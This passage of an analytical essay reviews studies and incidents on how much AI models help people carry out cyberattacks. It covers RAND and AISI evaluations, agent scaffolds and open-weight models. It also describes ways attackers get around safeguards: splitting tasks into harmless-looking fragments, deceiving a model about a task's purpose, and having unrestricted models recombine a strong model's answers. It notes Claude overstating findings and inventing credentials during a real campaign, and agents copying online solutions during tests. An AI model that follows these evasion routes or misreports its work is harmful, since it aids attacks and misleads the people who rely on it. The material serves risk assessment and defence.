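The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial of AI help with hacking. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, report that 157 people took part between September 2025 and January 2026, some of them novices and others with technical skills. Half could use leading models of the time, including GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the other half worked without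 AI. RAND adds in a later report that participants had eight hours for the challenges and that some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity.

The exercises were "capture the flag" challenges, in which people prove they have broken into a practice system by finding a hidden piece of text. The challenges formed three chains, each representing a whole attack. In such an attack, each stage usually depends on access or information gained in the one before. Participants therefore had to make their results fit together, which nobody in the Boston biology trial had to do between tasks.

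In most comparisons, AI had no statistically significant effect on how many people completed a chain. On the two harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without it. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues treat this as limited evidence that novices gain more.

A trial of this size could easily miss a real 18-point gain, which would be important. Suppose 8 of 40 novices finish without AI and 15 of 40 finish with it. The gap is 17.5 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to +37, so chance could explain it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 38%, a trial would need about 96 novices in each group, and RAND had 157 participants across all skill levels, so we can't tell from this trial whether AI helps novices complete an easy attack.

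Almost nobody finished the harder chains, so completion rates couldn't differ much and more participants would have made little difference. It is clearer on these chains that the chatbots of 2025 were not enough to get these participants to the end in eight hours, though they may have brought some closer.

### Help with starting and help with finishing

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, the motivation to carry on, or both. They contrast it with "execution" uplift, which would improve people's chances on every task.

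The distinction matters more as attacks get harder. Suppose an attack has six stages, and a novice without AI has a 50% chance of passing the first. Her chance of passing each of the other five is 80% if the attack is easy and 40% if it is hard.

| Invented case | Finishes the easy chain | Finishes the hard chain |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 16% | 0.5% |
| AI halves the risk of failing at the first stage | 25% | 0.8% |
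| AI halves the risk of failing at each later stage | 30% | 8% |

Help with starting adds about 8 points on the easy chain and almost nothing on the hard one, which roughly matches RAND's results. Help of this kind would also explain why technical participants gained less, since they already knew how to begin.

If this reading is right, chatbots helped novices with the first steps but helped them much less with using the results of one stage in the next. That supports the sceptics, who say most attackers fail because they cannot put the pieces together.

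AI could also appear to help only at the start because of who reaches the later questions. If AI gets less able novices past the opening questions, the people who reach the later ones with AI will be less able on average than those who reach them without it. That difference could hide a benefit at the later stages. A trial could check this by starting some participants halfway through a chain and giving them the earlier results.

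The motivation that AI provided may also matter less outside a trial. A volunteer who gets stuck loses little by giving up, while someone hoping to make money from an attack has a reason to continue. But many potential attackers have probably never tried because they assumed it was too hard. Aguirre and colleagues advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences were not significant either. The comparison also includes only people who finished, so it loses the benefit of random assignment.

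Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse at least once, and 40% of those participants, or about a fifth of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues say the refusals made people less efficient. The trial therefore measured what people gained from models with safeguards on. Measuring how much the refusals held them back would have required another group using the same models without safeguards.

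### Nearly one step further

Che and colleagues tested split tasks more directly, using eight hacking tasks whose steps experts had checked. They first gave the steps to ten models from four families. The models rarely refused, even when they identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote functionally complete code.

In 101 attempts at the tasks, 38 novices used either AI-generated code or only the internet. With the code, they got 0.88 steps further on average (95% interval 0.16 to 1.71) and completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference and each task were equally likely to go either way, seven or more would favour the code about 3.5% of the time.

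A second analysis measured the effect within each task and then combined the eight results. It estimated a 59% chance that a random participant with the code would do better than a random participant without it. The interval, from 46% to 72%, includes 50%, which would mean no effect. Che and colleagues think this analysis probably lacked statistical power because it had only eight tasks. Each task also had only about 13 attempts, divided between the two conditions. The effect's direction is fairly consistent, but its size is very uncertain.

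The weakest participants seemed to benefit most. Among people who completed tasks in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed 47% of the gap to the top performers on average. The code may not explain all of this improvement. If Che and colleagues ranked people by their results without the code, the low group would include some who had just had a bad day and would probably have improved on their next attempt anyway.

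### What is one more step worth?

If a task has six steps and people stop at the first one they can't do, an average gain of 0.88 steps could mean many more completed attacks or no increase.

| Invented case | Average gain in steps | Finish without AI | Finish with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 of 100 people get to step three instead of step two | 0.88 | 0% | 0% |
| AI gets everyone past the first step, but the chance at each later step stays at 70% | 0.88 | 12% | 17% |
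| AI raises the chance at every step from 70% to 80% | 0.89 | 12% | 26% |
| 88 of 100 people get to step six instead of step five | 0.88 | 0% | 88% |

If the harm needs every step, only the last two columns matter. RAND's distinction is useful here because, in the second and third cases, help with starting and help throughout produce almost the same average gain in steps, but help throughout produces nearly three times the increase in completed attacks.

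Some attacks don't need every step, however. An intruder who gets into a network but can't go any further may be able to sell that access to someone who can. A completion rate understates the harm from attacks like this because it doesn't count partial progress.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

| | Aguirre and colleagues | Che and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 157 novices and technical people | 38 novices, 101 attempts |
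| Who supplied the steps | Participants had to find a way through, though questions divided up each chain | The researchers, with experts checking them |
| Help from AI | Answers from chatbots | AI-generated code |
| Main measure | Completing a whole chain | Number of steps completed |
| Main result | Generally no significant uplift | 0.88 of a step further |

The trials reached different main findings partly because they measured different things. A participant who gets from the second step to the fifth adds three steps to one study's score and nothing to the other's. This helps explain how the study with a quarter as many participants found a significant effect. Both results are consistent with AI code and advice helping beginners get somewhat further but helping few of them finish anything difficult.

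The studies also tested different parts of the attacker's job. Che's participants already had a workable list of steps, while RAND's novices had to do more of the planning themselves. The novices gained most at the beginning, where people who don't know how to approach the problem are most likely to give up.

As in the biology trials, nobody had to split a task while hiding its purpose, so an attacker who has to do that would probably gain less from the same models.

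### Earlier and looser evidence

A trial at Meta two years earlier also found small gains for novices and no completed attacks. The trial, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), included 62 employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical people from other fields. Each person spent an hour on a practice attack without a language model, then an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty with Meta's Llama 3 405B.

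With the model, novices completed 22% more phases and took about nine minutes less on each. Experts completed 6% fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of an attack in either hour. Everyone worked without the model first, so the novices may have improved because they had just practised. Wan and colleagues also note that the second hour sometimes ran into people's meetings, which may have made them rush and do worse. One expert said the model was good at evaluating possible next steps but poor at identifying which specific exploit to try.

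Public contests have more participants but give weaker evidence of cause and effect. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams in a November 2025 contest. About 73% of the AI teams solved at least one of the 36 challenges, compared with 46% of the human-only teams.

Hack The Box, which sells security training, advertises a solve rate 3.2 times as high for the AI teams as for human teams. That figure is an average of the ratios for each challenge, so challenges that very few human teams solved can have a large influence on it. By the company's other figures, AI teams solved about 2.7 times as many challenges per team. Teams also chose whether to enter with AI, and those able to set up an agent may have been more skilled to begin with.

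The AI teams' advantage was largest on medium-difficulty challenges and smaller on hard ones. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, and the best AI team solved 32. The challenges were separate, so a team could do well without using the result of one in another.

The smallest study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed one undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an AI agent on contest challenges. The student tried many strategies and spent little time on each. Because the study had only one participant and no comparison, it can't show whether AI improved the outcome.

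### What people did with the answers

Chat records help explain why people got so little from capable models. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 participants in a 24-hour university contest with 17 new challenges. They gave participants an assistant based on Claude models and analysed 2,299 messages from the 38 who used it.

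Beforehand, 80% of participants said they would work with the AI by trial and error, but the most common approach was to give it the whole challenge. When it suggested a command or some code, people typically returned with the output 23 seconds later, and they rejected less than 1% of such suggestions after looking at them. The person who wrote the challenges reviewed some of the conversations and thought users were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer, without seeming to assess the steps themselves.

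Someone who works like this does little of an integrator's job. If the first description leaves out something important, the model starts with the wrong approach and the person keeps giving it results from that approach. The reviewer saw this happen to participants with little security knowledge on the harder challenges. The strongest participants avoided it by telling the model what they suspected and choosing which results and error messages to show it.

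Some of the weakest teams repeatedly asked for a full solution in the same conversation. They gave the model no new information, and its earlier attempts stayed in the conversation. This approach worked 13% of the time, about half the overall success rate for people with little experience of AI.

Experience with AI seemed to make up for some missing security knowledge. Among participants who knew little about security, 91% of those with a lot of AI experience solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with little. However, Tang and colleagues measured AI experience by how many security challenges people had previously solved with AI, so the experienced group had also practiced hacking more. The groups were small, and the study did not randomly assign anyone to work without AI.

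People with little or no AI experience made up just over half of the participants, but their conversations contained 91% of the assistant's refusals. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to how those people used the assistant. If the same is true of attackers, refusals will hinder beginners more than experienced users, who are better able to turn an answer into a working attack.

One beginner with no background in any of the contest's subjects did better by asking the assistant to explain things, then using what they learned in the next request. This participant solved several challenges and finished second among those with no experience, but still said the greatest limitation was not knowing what to ask.

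The models were capable of more than most of these people got them to do. When Tang and colleagues ran the same Claude models as agents on the same challenges, without a person relaying messages, the best one scored enough points to place second among the human teams.

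## Do AI agents remove the need for a person to join the pieces?

The contestants Tang and colleagues studied mostly relayed messages between a model and a computer, which an agent can do itself. In software, the best agents of 2026 can take a goal, work out the steps and join the results without a person, at least in undefended practice networks. This helps an attacker only if they can get such an agent to pursue a harmful goal. The most capable models refuse many of these goals, which leaves the attacker with less capable models that don't refuse.

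### How a scaffold takes over the integrator's work

The scaffold runs a language model in a repeating cycle. It prompts the model for a plan and saves it in a file. The model chooses a step and writes a command, such as one that starts a program. The scaffold runs the command and returns the output, including any error message, to the model. The model compares the output with the expected result, records what it found, changes the plan if necessary, and chooses the next step. The cycle ends when the agent judges that it has reached the goal or when it runs out of time or money.

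The saved notes matter because a long job produces far more text than a model can take in at once. An agent that has written down the sensor's voltage can look it up 300 steps later.

Suppose the gardener has an agent write all the software for her weather station, and one part again stores temperatures in tenths of a degree while the display treats them as whole degrees. The agent runs both parts together as soon as it has written them, sees a reading of 215 and corrects the display. It could fix the mismatch without foreseeing it because a temperature of 215 degrees is obviously wrong.

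In the earlier arithmetic, noticing nine errors out of ten raised the chance of finishing a 20-step project from 12% to 80%, and a scaffold makes that kind of checking easy. But it runs only the tests the model generates, so if none of them checks for a clock, the station will still lack one.

Earlier agents were often poor at deciding what to do next. SC Media describes a test in which agents did worse with the whole target than when researchers pointed them at each part of it. Success typically cost 2 to 2.5 times as much, because the agents jumped between leads and rarely followed one far enough. More time did not always help. Anthropic reports that in a June 2025 contest, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place. It solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

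### The challenges that defeated people with chatbots

In RAND's human trial, almost nobody finished the harder attack chains, even with 2025 chatbots. RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total model fees. The researchers put no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process froze.

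Three things had changed since the first study: the models were newer, a scaffold ran them, and they operated the computer directly instead of through a person. To separate these effects, researchers would also have to run the 2025 models as agents and give people the 2026 models as chatbots.

Other studies show that both the scaffold and the model matter. Tang and colleagues used the same models as assistants and as agents, so the agents' better results came from the scaffold and from removing the person. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on scenarios in which an agent has to plan and carry out a whole attack and recover from its own failures. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 27% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra, the better model, succeeded 59% of the time. These studies don't show how much of the improvement on RAND's challenges came from the model and how much came from the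 scaffold.

RAND concludes that anyone who can install Claude Code can now solve these challenges, but this is an inference, because its researchers ran the agent themselves. The inference is fairly small because the prompts required no expertise, though a beginner might not notice that a process has frozen. RAND accepts that some people would find the installation daunting, but expects this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help with it.

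The low cost partly reflects reuse of earlier work. In at least one case, a model saved time and money by building on what a different model had already achieved on the same target, so a fresh start would have cost more. Nobody passed the first model's work to the second, which found the intermediate result on the target itself.

Agents can also look up a solution instead of working it out. NIST, the American standards agency, checked attempts at 40 practice challenges and found that GPT-5 had used a solution from the internet in three cases and o3 had in one. It found no cases for the other models, so the problem seems rare, but it can make a test look harder than it was.

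### Thirty-two steps in a row

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has built longer tests that it calls cyber ranges. One of them, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The steps form a chain, so being good at most of them is not enough to complete the attack.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the chain. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts must therefore have reached about step 18 on average, so even the failed attempts joined many results.

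By May, AISI had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a difference as large as 3 against 6 would still appear more than a third of the time, so these numbers alone are weak evidence of progress. The newer version also completed AISI's other range in 3 of 10 attempts, which is more convincing because no model had completed that range before.

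If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, raising the reliability of each step from about 96% to about 98% would double the share of attacks that complete the chain, from 30% to 60%.

Both ranges were easy targets in some ways. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off a security alert had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

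### Longer tasks and the limits of the tests

A second way to measure progress is to look at the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted as the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses short, self-contained hacking tasks to find the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At the first rate, the length would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on a separate set of software tasks.

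The newest models are too capable for these tests to measure well. Only six of AISI's tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for those six. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tests can't show where it would begin to fail. METR likewise says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

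AISI's figures probably understate what the models can do. To keep results comparable over the years, AISI used a simple scaffold and limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In the ranges it allowed 100 million tokens, and the models' results were still improving at that limit.

Task length is also an imperfect measure of how well an agent can join pieces, because a single hard puzzle can take an expert eight hours without having many parts that need to fit together. The ranges are a better test of joining, but AISI had only two of them in May.

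### A network with no planned way in

The older ranges also helped the agents because experts had arranged the weaknesses into a route, so a working list of steps existed for the agent to find. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, which lost a twelfth run to an unrelated technical fault. AISI gave the agents no internet access, so they could not have looked anything up online.

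The agents received only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's technical report, which says that the agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and "combined what they learned across systems". The agents did the integrator's whole job, including splitting up the task, which researchers had done for the agents or the novices in many earlier studies.

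GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra's. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports a time of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably its fastest run, and says AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range.

The model succeeded in all 12 runs, but it may not always succeed. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 about one time in 20. Even that rate would be far beyond anything an agent had done in "The Last Ones".

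A misconfigured router in the range made the task easier than AISI had intended. It let the agents reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones, although they still had no login details. AISI had also turned off a standard Windows protection for technical reasons. Security software ran on the machines, but no security team watched for intruders or responded to them. The network was small, had no real users, and used no cloud services, which most organisations rely on.

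Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on security, said the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that it also does not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But he pointed out that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

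### Hiding the goal or knowing it

AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the agents in Zero Energy could be given the whole goal without refusing it. An attacker who uses a public model faces safeguards and has to decide how much of the goal to reveal.

An agent that knows the whole task can make the parts fit. For example, if it knows that a box is for a thermometer, it can choose a white one with slats. But its safeguards have the same information, and the agents in *Hidden in Plain Sight* refused whole tasks far more often than split ones. An agent that sees only a fragment has less reason to refuse, but it is also less likely to notice that its part won't fit.

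| Arrangement | Who knows the whole goal | What a strong model's safeguards receive | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong agent gets the whole task | The agent | Everything | It may refuse |
| Several strong agents get a fragment each | Whoever wrote the fragments | Fragments | Missing context, and someone still has to plan |
| A weak agent without restrictions works alone | The agent | Nothing | It may not be capable enough |
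| A weak agent without restrictions consults a strong model | The weak agent | Fragments | It has to ask the right questions and join the answers |

A shared workspace, like the simulated company in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, eases the trade-off because a later agent can adapt its work to the files already there. But seeing more of the project, which helps an agent make its part fit, also gives it more evidence of what the parts are for.

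Developers are trying to make it harder for attackers to hide a harmful task by splitting it up. OpenAI's *path to astra* describes safeguards that use context from several conversations and wider monitoring of accounts that the company considers high-risk. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because those requests were for forbidden help, the results are weak evidence of how Astra handles fragments that look harmless. Monitoring across conversations is more relevant to such fragments, but a company can connect only the activity on its own service that it can trace to the same user.

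Better monitoring pushes attackers towards the setups in the last two rows of the table, where the model that knows the goal runs on the attacker's own computer. Anyone can download, change and run an open-weight model ("open model" below), and its developer can't monitor it or withdraw it afterwards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards barely impeded its tests of two such models in 2026. Attackers who take this route are limited by the model's ability.

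### When can a weak model use a strong model's answers?

Suppose an open model can finish software projects that would take an expert up to two hours. With a strong model's answers, it can finish projects of up to four hours. It fails at longer projects because it loses track of the plan or doesn't detect which answer is wrong.

Recombination helps the attacker only on projects that take between two and four hours, where the weak model can join answers that it couldn't have produced. He doesn't need the strong model for a one-hour project, and on an eight-hour project the weak model can't join the strong model's answers.

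If a new open model can finish four-hour projects alone, the strong model's refusals no longer protect against projects of up to that length. The new model may also be able to join the strong model's answers for projects of up to, say, seven hours, so recombination now matters for longer projects than before. An attacker can do more than before at every project length, even if the strong model's answers now contribute less.

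On Brown's biology questions, the best open model gained nothing from GPT-5's answers, which marks the lower limit. It still gained from Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, so the range had not disappeared.

The range also depends on why a weak model fails. GLM-5.2, the most capable open model for cyber tasks when AISI tested it in mid-2026, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of "The Last Ones" and then stalled. AISI says that such a result doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. If it lacked the skill for one step, one good answer might be enough for it to continue. If it couldn't sustain the plan, more answers would only give it more to keep track of. Evaluators could find out by restarting stalled agents on a cyber range just past the step where they stopped and counting how many finish.

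### How far behind are open models?

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models of February on AISI's short tasks. On the ranges, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore puts the lag behind closed models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Open models' lag was longer on the ranges, where an agent has to sustain an attack over many steps, than on the short tasks. If this holds up, they are further behind at joining the pieces than at answering the separate questions, so they would be less useful to an attacker who wants a model to do the joining. AISI treats the ranges as weaker evidence because there are so few.

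A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because closed models may be improving faster. If the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, closed models can complete tasks about

2^(L / D)

times as long as open ones can. The table gives this ratio for AISI's estimate of 4.7 months and for a faster rate of three months, which is invented.

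| Lag of open models | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 7 months | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 10 months | 4.4 | 10.1 |

If closed models have kept doubling every 4.7 months, the ratio has fallen from between 2.4 and 4.4 in 2025 to between 1.8 and 2.8 today. But if closed models now double every three months, today's ratio is between 2.5 and 5.0, at least as large as in 2025. The faster rate is a realistic possibility because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the old trend. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those two models' jump.

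This ratio is also a rough upper limit on how much recombination can add, since a weak model with a strong model's help will seldom get further than the strong model would on its own. Some very regular tasks, such as the puzzle that MAKER solved, are exceptions. The limit is lower for most attackers because they can't use the very best models. RAND, for example, describes Mythos Preview as a restricted-access model.

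The open models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a range, using 100 million tokens, costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other open model it tested. An attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model occasionally succeeds, and V4-Pro fell behind even Claude Sonnet 4.5 on "The Last Ones".

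Help Net Security reports that by December the NCSC was using an estimate of four to six months and expected open models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027. An attacker with such a model could give it the whole goal, as AISI did in Zero Energy, and would then have no reason to split up that kind of task or ask a model that might refuse.

### What the agents didn't have to do

These tests mostly did not cover breaking into the network. In AISI's first two ranges the agents started with access, and in Zero Energy the faulty router gave them part of that access. AISI plans to test the next version from starting positions both outside and inside the network.

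The agents also faced no active defenders, so an error cost them a few cents and couldn't get them shut out. RAND and AISI both say that future tests need such defenders. Those tests are expensive, and their results will depend on the defenders' skill, so models will be harder to compare.

Real software is harder than some of these exercises too. Irregular also tested the two OpenAI models on finding unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on the easy challenges, and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top category. Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* also notes that its cost per success excludes developing the agent and other expenses of a real operation.

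Even so, attackers are already using agents of this kind against real organisations. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the NCSC has recorded a marked rise in such attacks since September 2026. The NCSC says the attacks were fast, persistent and cheap, but exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked.

None of the agents in these tests did physical work. AISI reports that leading models far outperform people with doctorates on its written biology questions and have made considerable progress at writing laboratory procedures and diagnosing problems, but that knowledge alone is far from enough to match the support a researcher with a doctorate gives in the laboratory. A scaffold can save and revise a plan for a physical project, but it can't carry out the plan or see what failed, so a person still has to do much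 of the joining and tell the agent what went wrong.

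## What do recorded cases of misuse show?

Unlike most tests, recorded cases involve attackers with their own goals and victims who may notice and respond. Some attackers have combined AI models' work into successful computer break-ins, usually with a skilled person or a purpose-built program keeping track of the plan. The published biology cases don't show a beginner doing anything similar with a physical weapon.

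### A campaign with about thirty targets

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions, which is about one target in seven if a handful means four or five.

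Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. People chose the targets, decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, and made the final decision about which data to take.

Those minutes don't include the work people did beforehand. The group had built a software framework that split each attack into technical tasks, gave them to separate instances of Claude, recorded their progress and combined the results over several days. The framework relied mostly on existing tools, and the group's own code mainly connected them. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people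 built the framework and that this was the hardest part.

This supports the sceptics' view that joining the pieces takes expertise, but the group had to do most of that work only once. If the framework took 900 hours to build, the work would average 30 hours per target for 30 targets and three hours for 300.

The operators and their framework kept track of the overall goal, while the Claude instances that carried out the tasks lacked the wider context. The operators also deceived Claude about the purpose of the work, so the case doesn't show whether splitting up the tasks would have been enough without the deception.

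Claude's mistakes limited the campaign. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as login details that didn't work or "discoveries" that were already public. The group had to check its claims carefully, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. CyberScoop counts at least four steps where a person checked Claude's output before the attack continued. Some of these mistakes are easy to catch, because a login can be tested by trying it, but judging whether a stolen document is valuable takes more knowledge.

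### How much did the AI add?

Outsiders had little means of checking this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that investigators normally share, and that the methods it described were familiar and already detectable. Toby Murray similarly argues in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that without such traces, other organisations can't tell whether the same group attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the traces privately with technology companies and research labs. Some critics called the report "made up", according to BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025).

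Jen Easterly, a former head of the American cybersecurity agency CISA, accepted that the disclosure was useful but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had sped up and which ones standard tools could have done. This objection is the more important one for measuring uplift, because a model that does 85% of the work adds little if older software would have done 80% of it.

Klein estimates that without Claude, the work would have taken a team of about ten people. This is the closest thing to a comparison, but it is an informed guess by an employee of the company that makes the model. Even if he is right, a state can presumably find ten hackers, so Claude let this group do more with fewer people but may not have given it any new ability. Needing fewer people could matter more to a criminal who can't hire a team.

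The group may also be a poor guide to how other states work. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American company's model, where they were likely to be detected, and suggested they wanted to be seen.

### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, published a study of attackers' own records. Coding agents often save a user's prompts on the computer where they run, and some attackers had left these files exposed. The evidence therefore doesn't depend on what AI companies choose to disclose.

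Talos found that the operator's existing skill largely determined the result. Novices could build tools that "technically work" but had limited functions, and they could do little to improve or update them. Skilled operators built far more powerful systems. Most of the cases below involve people whose skill falls between these two levels.

| What the operator built | Operator's skill, as Talos judged it | Result | What went wrong |
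|---|---|---|---|
| A tool for overloading websites | Little understanding of programming | A basic version that worked | Repairs took constant effort, and the model began to refuse |
| A bulk-mail platform | Good with mail, novice to intermediate as a programmer | A system with tens of millions of address records | Mail failed authentication checks, and the statistics were unreliable |
| A system for collecting login details | Intermediate operator, novice to intermediate programmer | Data from 54 systems | Some features did not do what they claimed |
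| A set of tests against websites | Junior to intermediate security tester | Working test programs | About 1.9 million login attempts, none successful |

The third operator got data from about 0.6% of the 9,180 systems on his starting list. This doesn't tell us how often his program failed, because many of the other systems may not have had the weakness he was looking for. But it does show how a crude program can be good enough for an attacker with thousands of possible victims, since it doesn't need to work on most of them.

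The Talos study supports both sides of the argument about recombination. Some novices got a working tool that they probably couldn't have written themselves, which counts against the claim that only experts can turn AI answers into something usable. The same people got stuck when the tool needed changing, as sceptics would expect of someone who doesn't know how the parts fit together. The main difficulty seems to have shifted from building the first version to keeping it working.

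That offers more protection the longer the attacker needs the tool. Suppose the tool will need six repairs over a year and becomes useless if any of them fails. A novice who manages each repair 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of keeping it working all year, while an expert who manages 95% has about a 74% chance. If the attack takes one afternoon and needs no repairs, the novice and the expert do equally well.

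### Repairing the repairs

The bulk-mail case is the best record of this maintenance. The operator usually stated the result he wanted and left the AI to choose a method, make the changes and check them. Throughout the period the logs cover, his messages had a daily pass rate of 0.0% on a standard check that they came from his domain, and Gmail eventually began to limit his mail.

He knew a lot about mail, so he noticed when the numbers looked wrong, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. But he couldn't find the cause himself and had to ask the AI to investigate its own work. Cisco Talos writes that "a substantial share" of the sessions consisted of the AI fixing problems its earlier changes had caused, though it gives no percentage.

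The earlier formula for checking assumes that a redone step is no worse than a new one and leaves the rest of the project alone. If each repair instead causes b new faults on average, every original fault will need

1 + b + b² + … = 1 / (1 − b)

repairs in total. That is two repairs when b is 0.5 and five when b is 0.8, and if b reaches 1 the work never ends. An operator who notices every error can still spend most of his time on repairs. This one got a working platform in the end, but Talos couldn't confirm that he ever sent the advertising campaign he had planned for it.

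Talos also describes a framework that comes close to a pure decomposition attack. The framework divided break-ins among more than a dozen specialised agents and 15 written procedures, and no agent had the whole objective. It ran without human help from the first search for information to lasting access, and its operators carried out a series of successful break-ins over several months. Talos found little or no sign that the models refused.

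In Glukhov's terms, the procedures contained S, the knowledge of how the pieces fit together. Someone had to write them, so the framework doesn't show that a person without expertise could have planned the attacks. But a procedure is easy to copy. Talos expects private packages of this kind to spread, and anyone who bought one would get the plan along with the agents.

### Small groups with many victims

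From the cyber cases in its September 2026 report, Anthropic draws the stronger conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. Its clearest example is one politically motivated person who had a list of 42 target organisations and broke into at least 14. He also built a platform for searching tens of millions of stolen personal records.

Another case involved a group in China that targeted about fifty organisations and, by Anthropic's account, broke into at least three. Two of its members were undergraduates, though one had interned at a security company. A lead AI agent split up the work, passed the parts to many other agents and kept notes so that they could continue later. The model therefore did some of the integrator's job, but people still took part directly in the break-ins.

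Across the cyber cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money. In several of the most serious breaches, a person directed every step. An operation that runs by itself can reach more victims at lower cost, but that doesn't make each breach worse. Anthropic adds that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique, so the attackers mostly worked in areas where the general plan is public.

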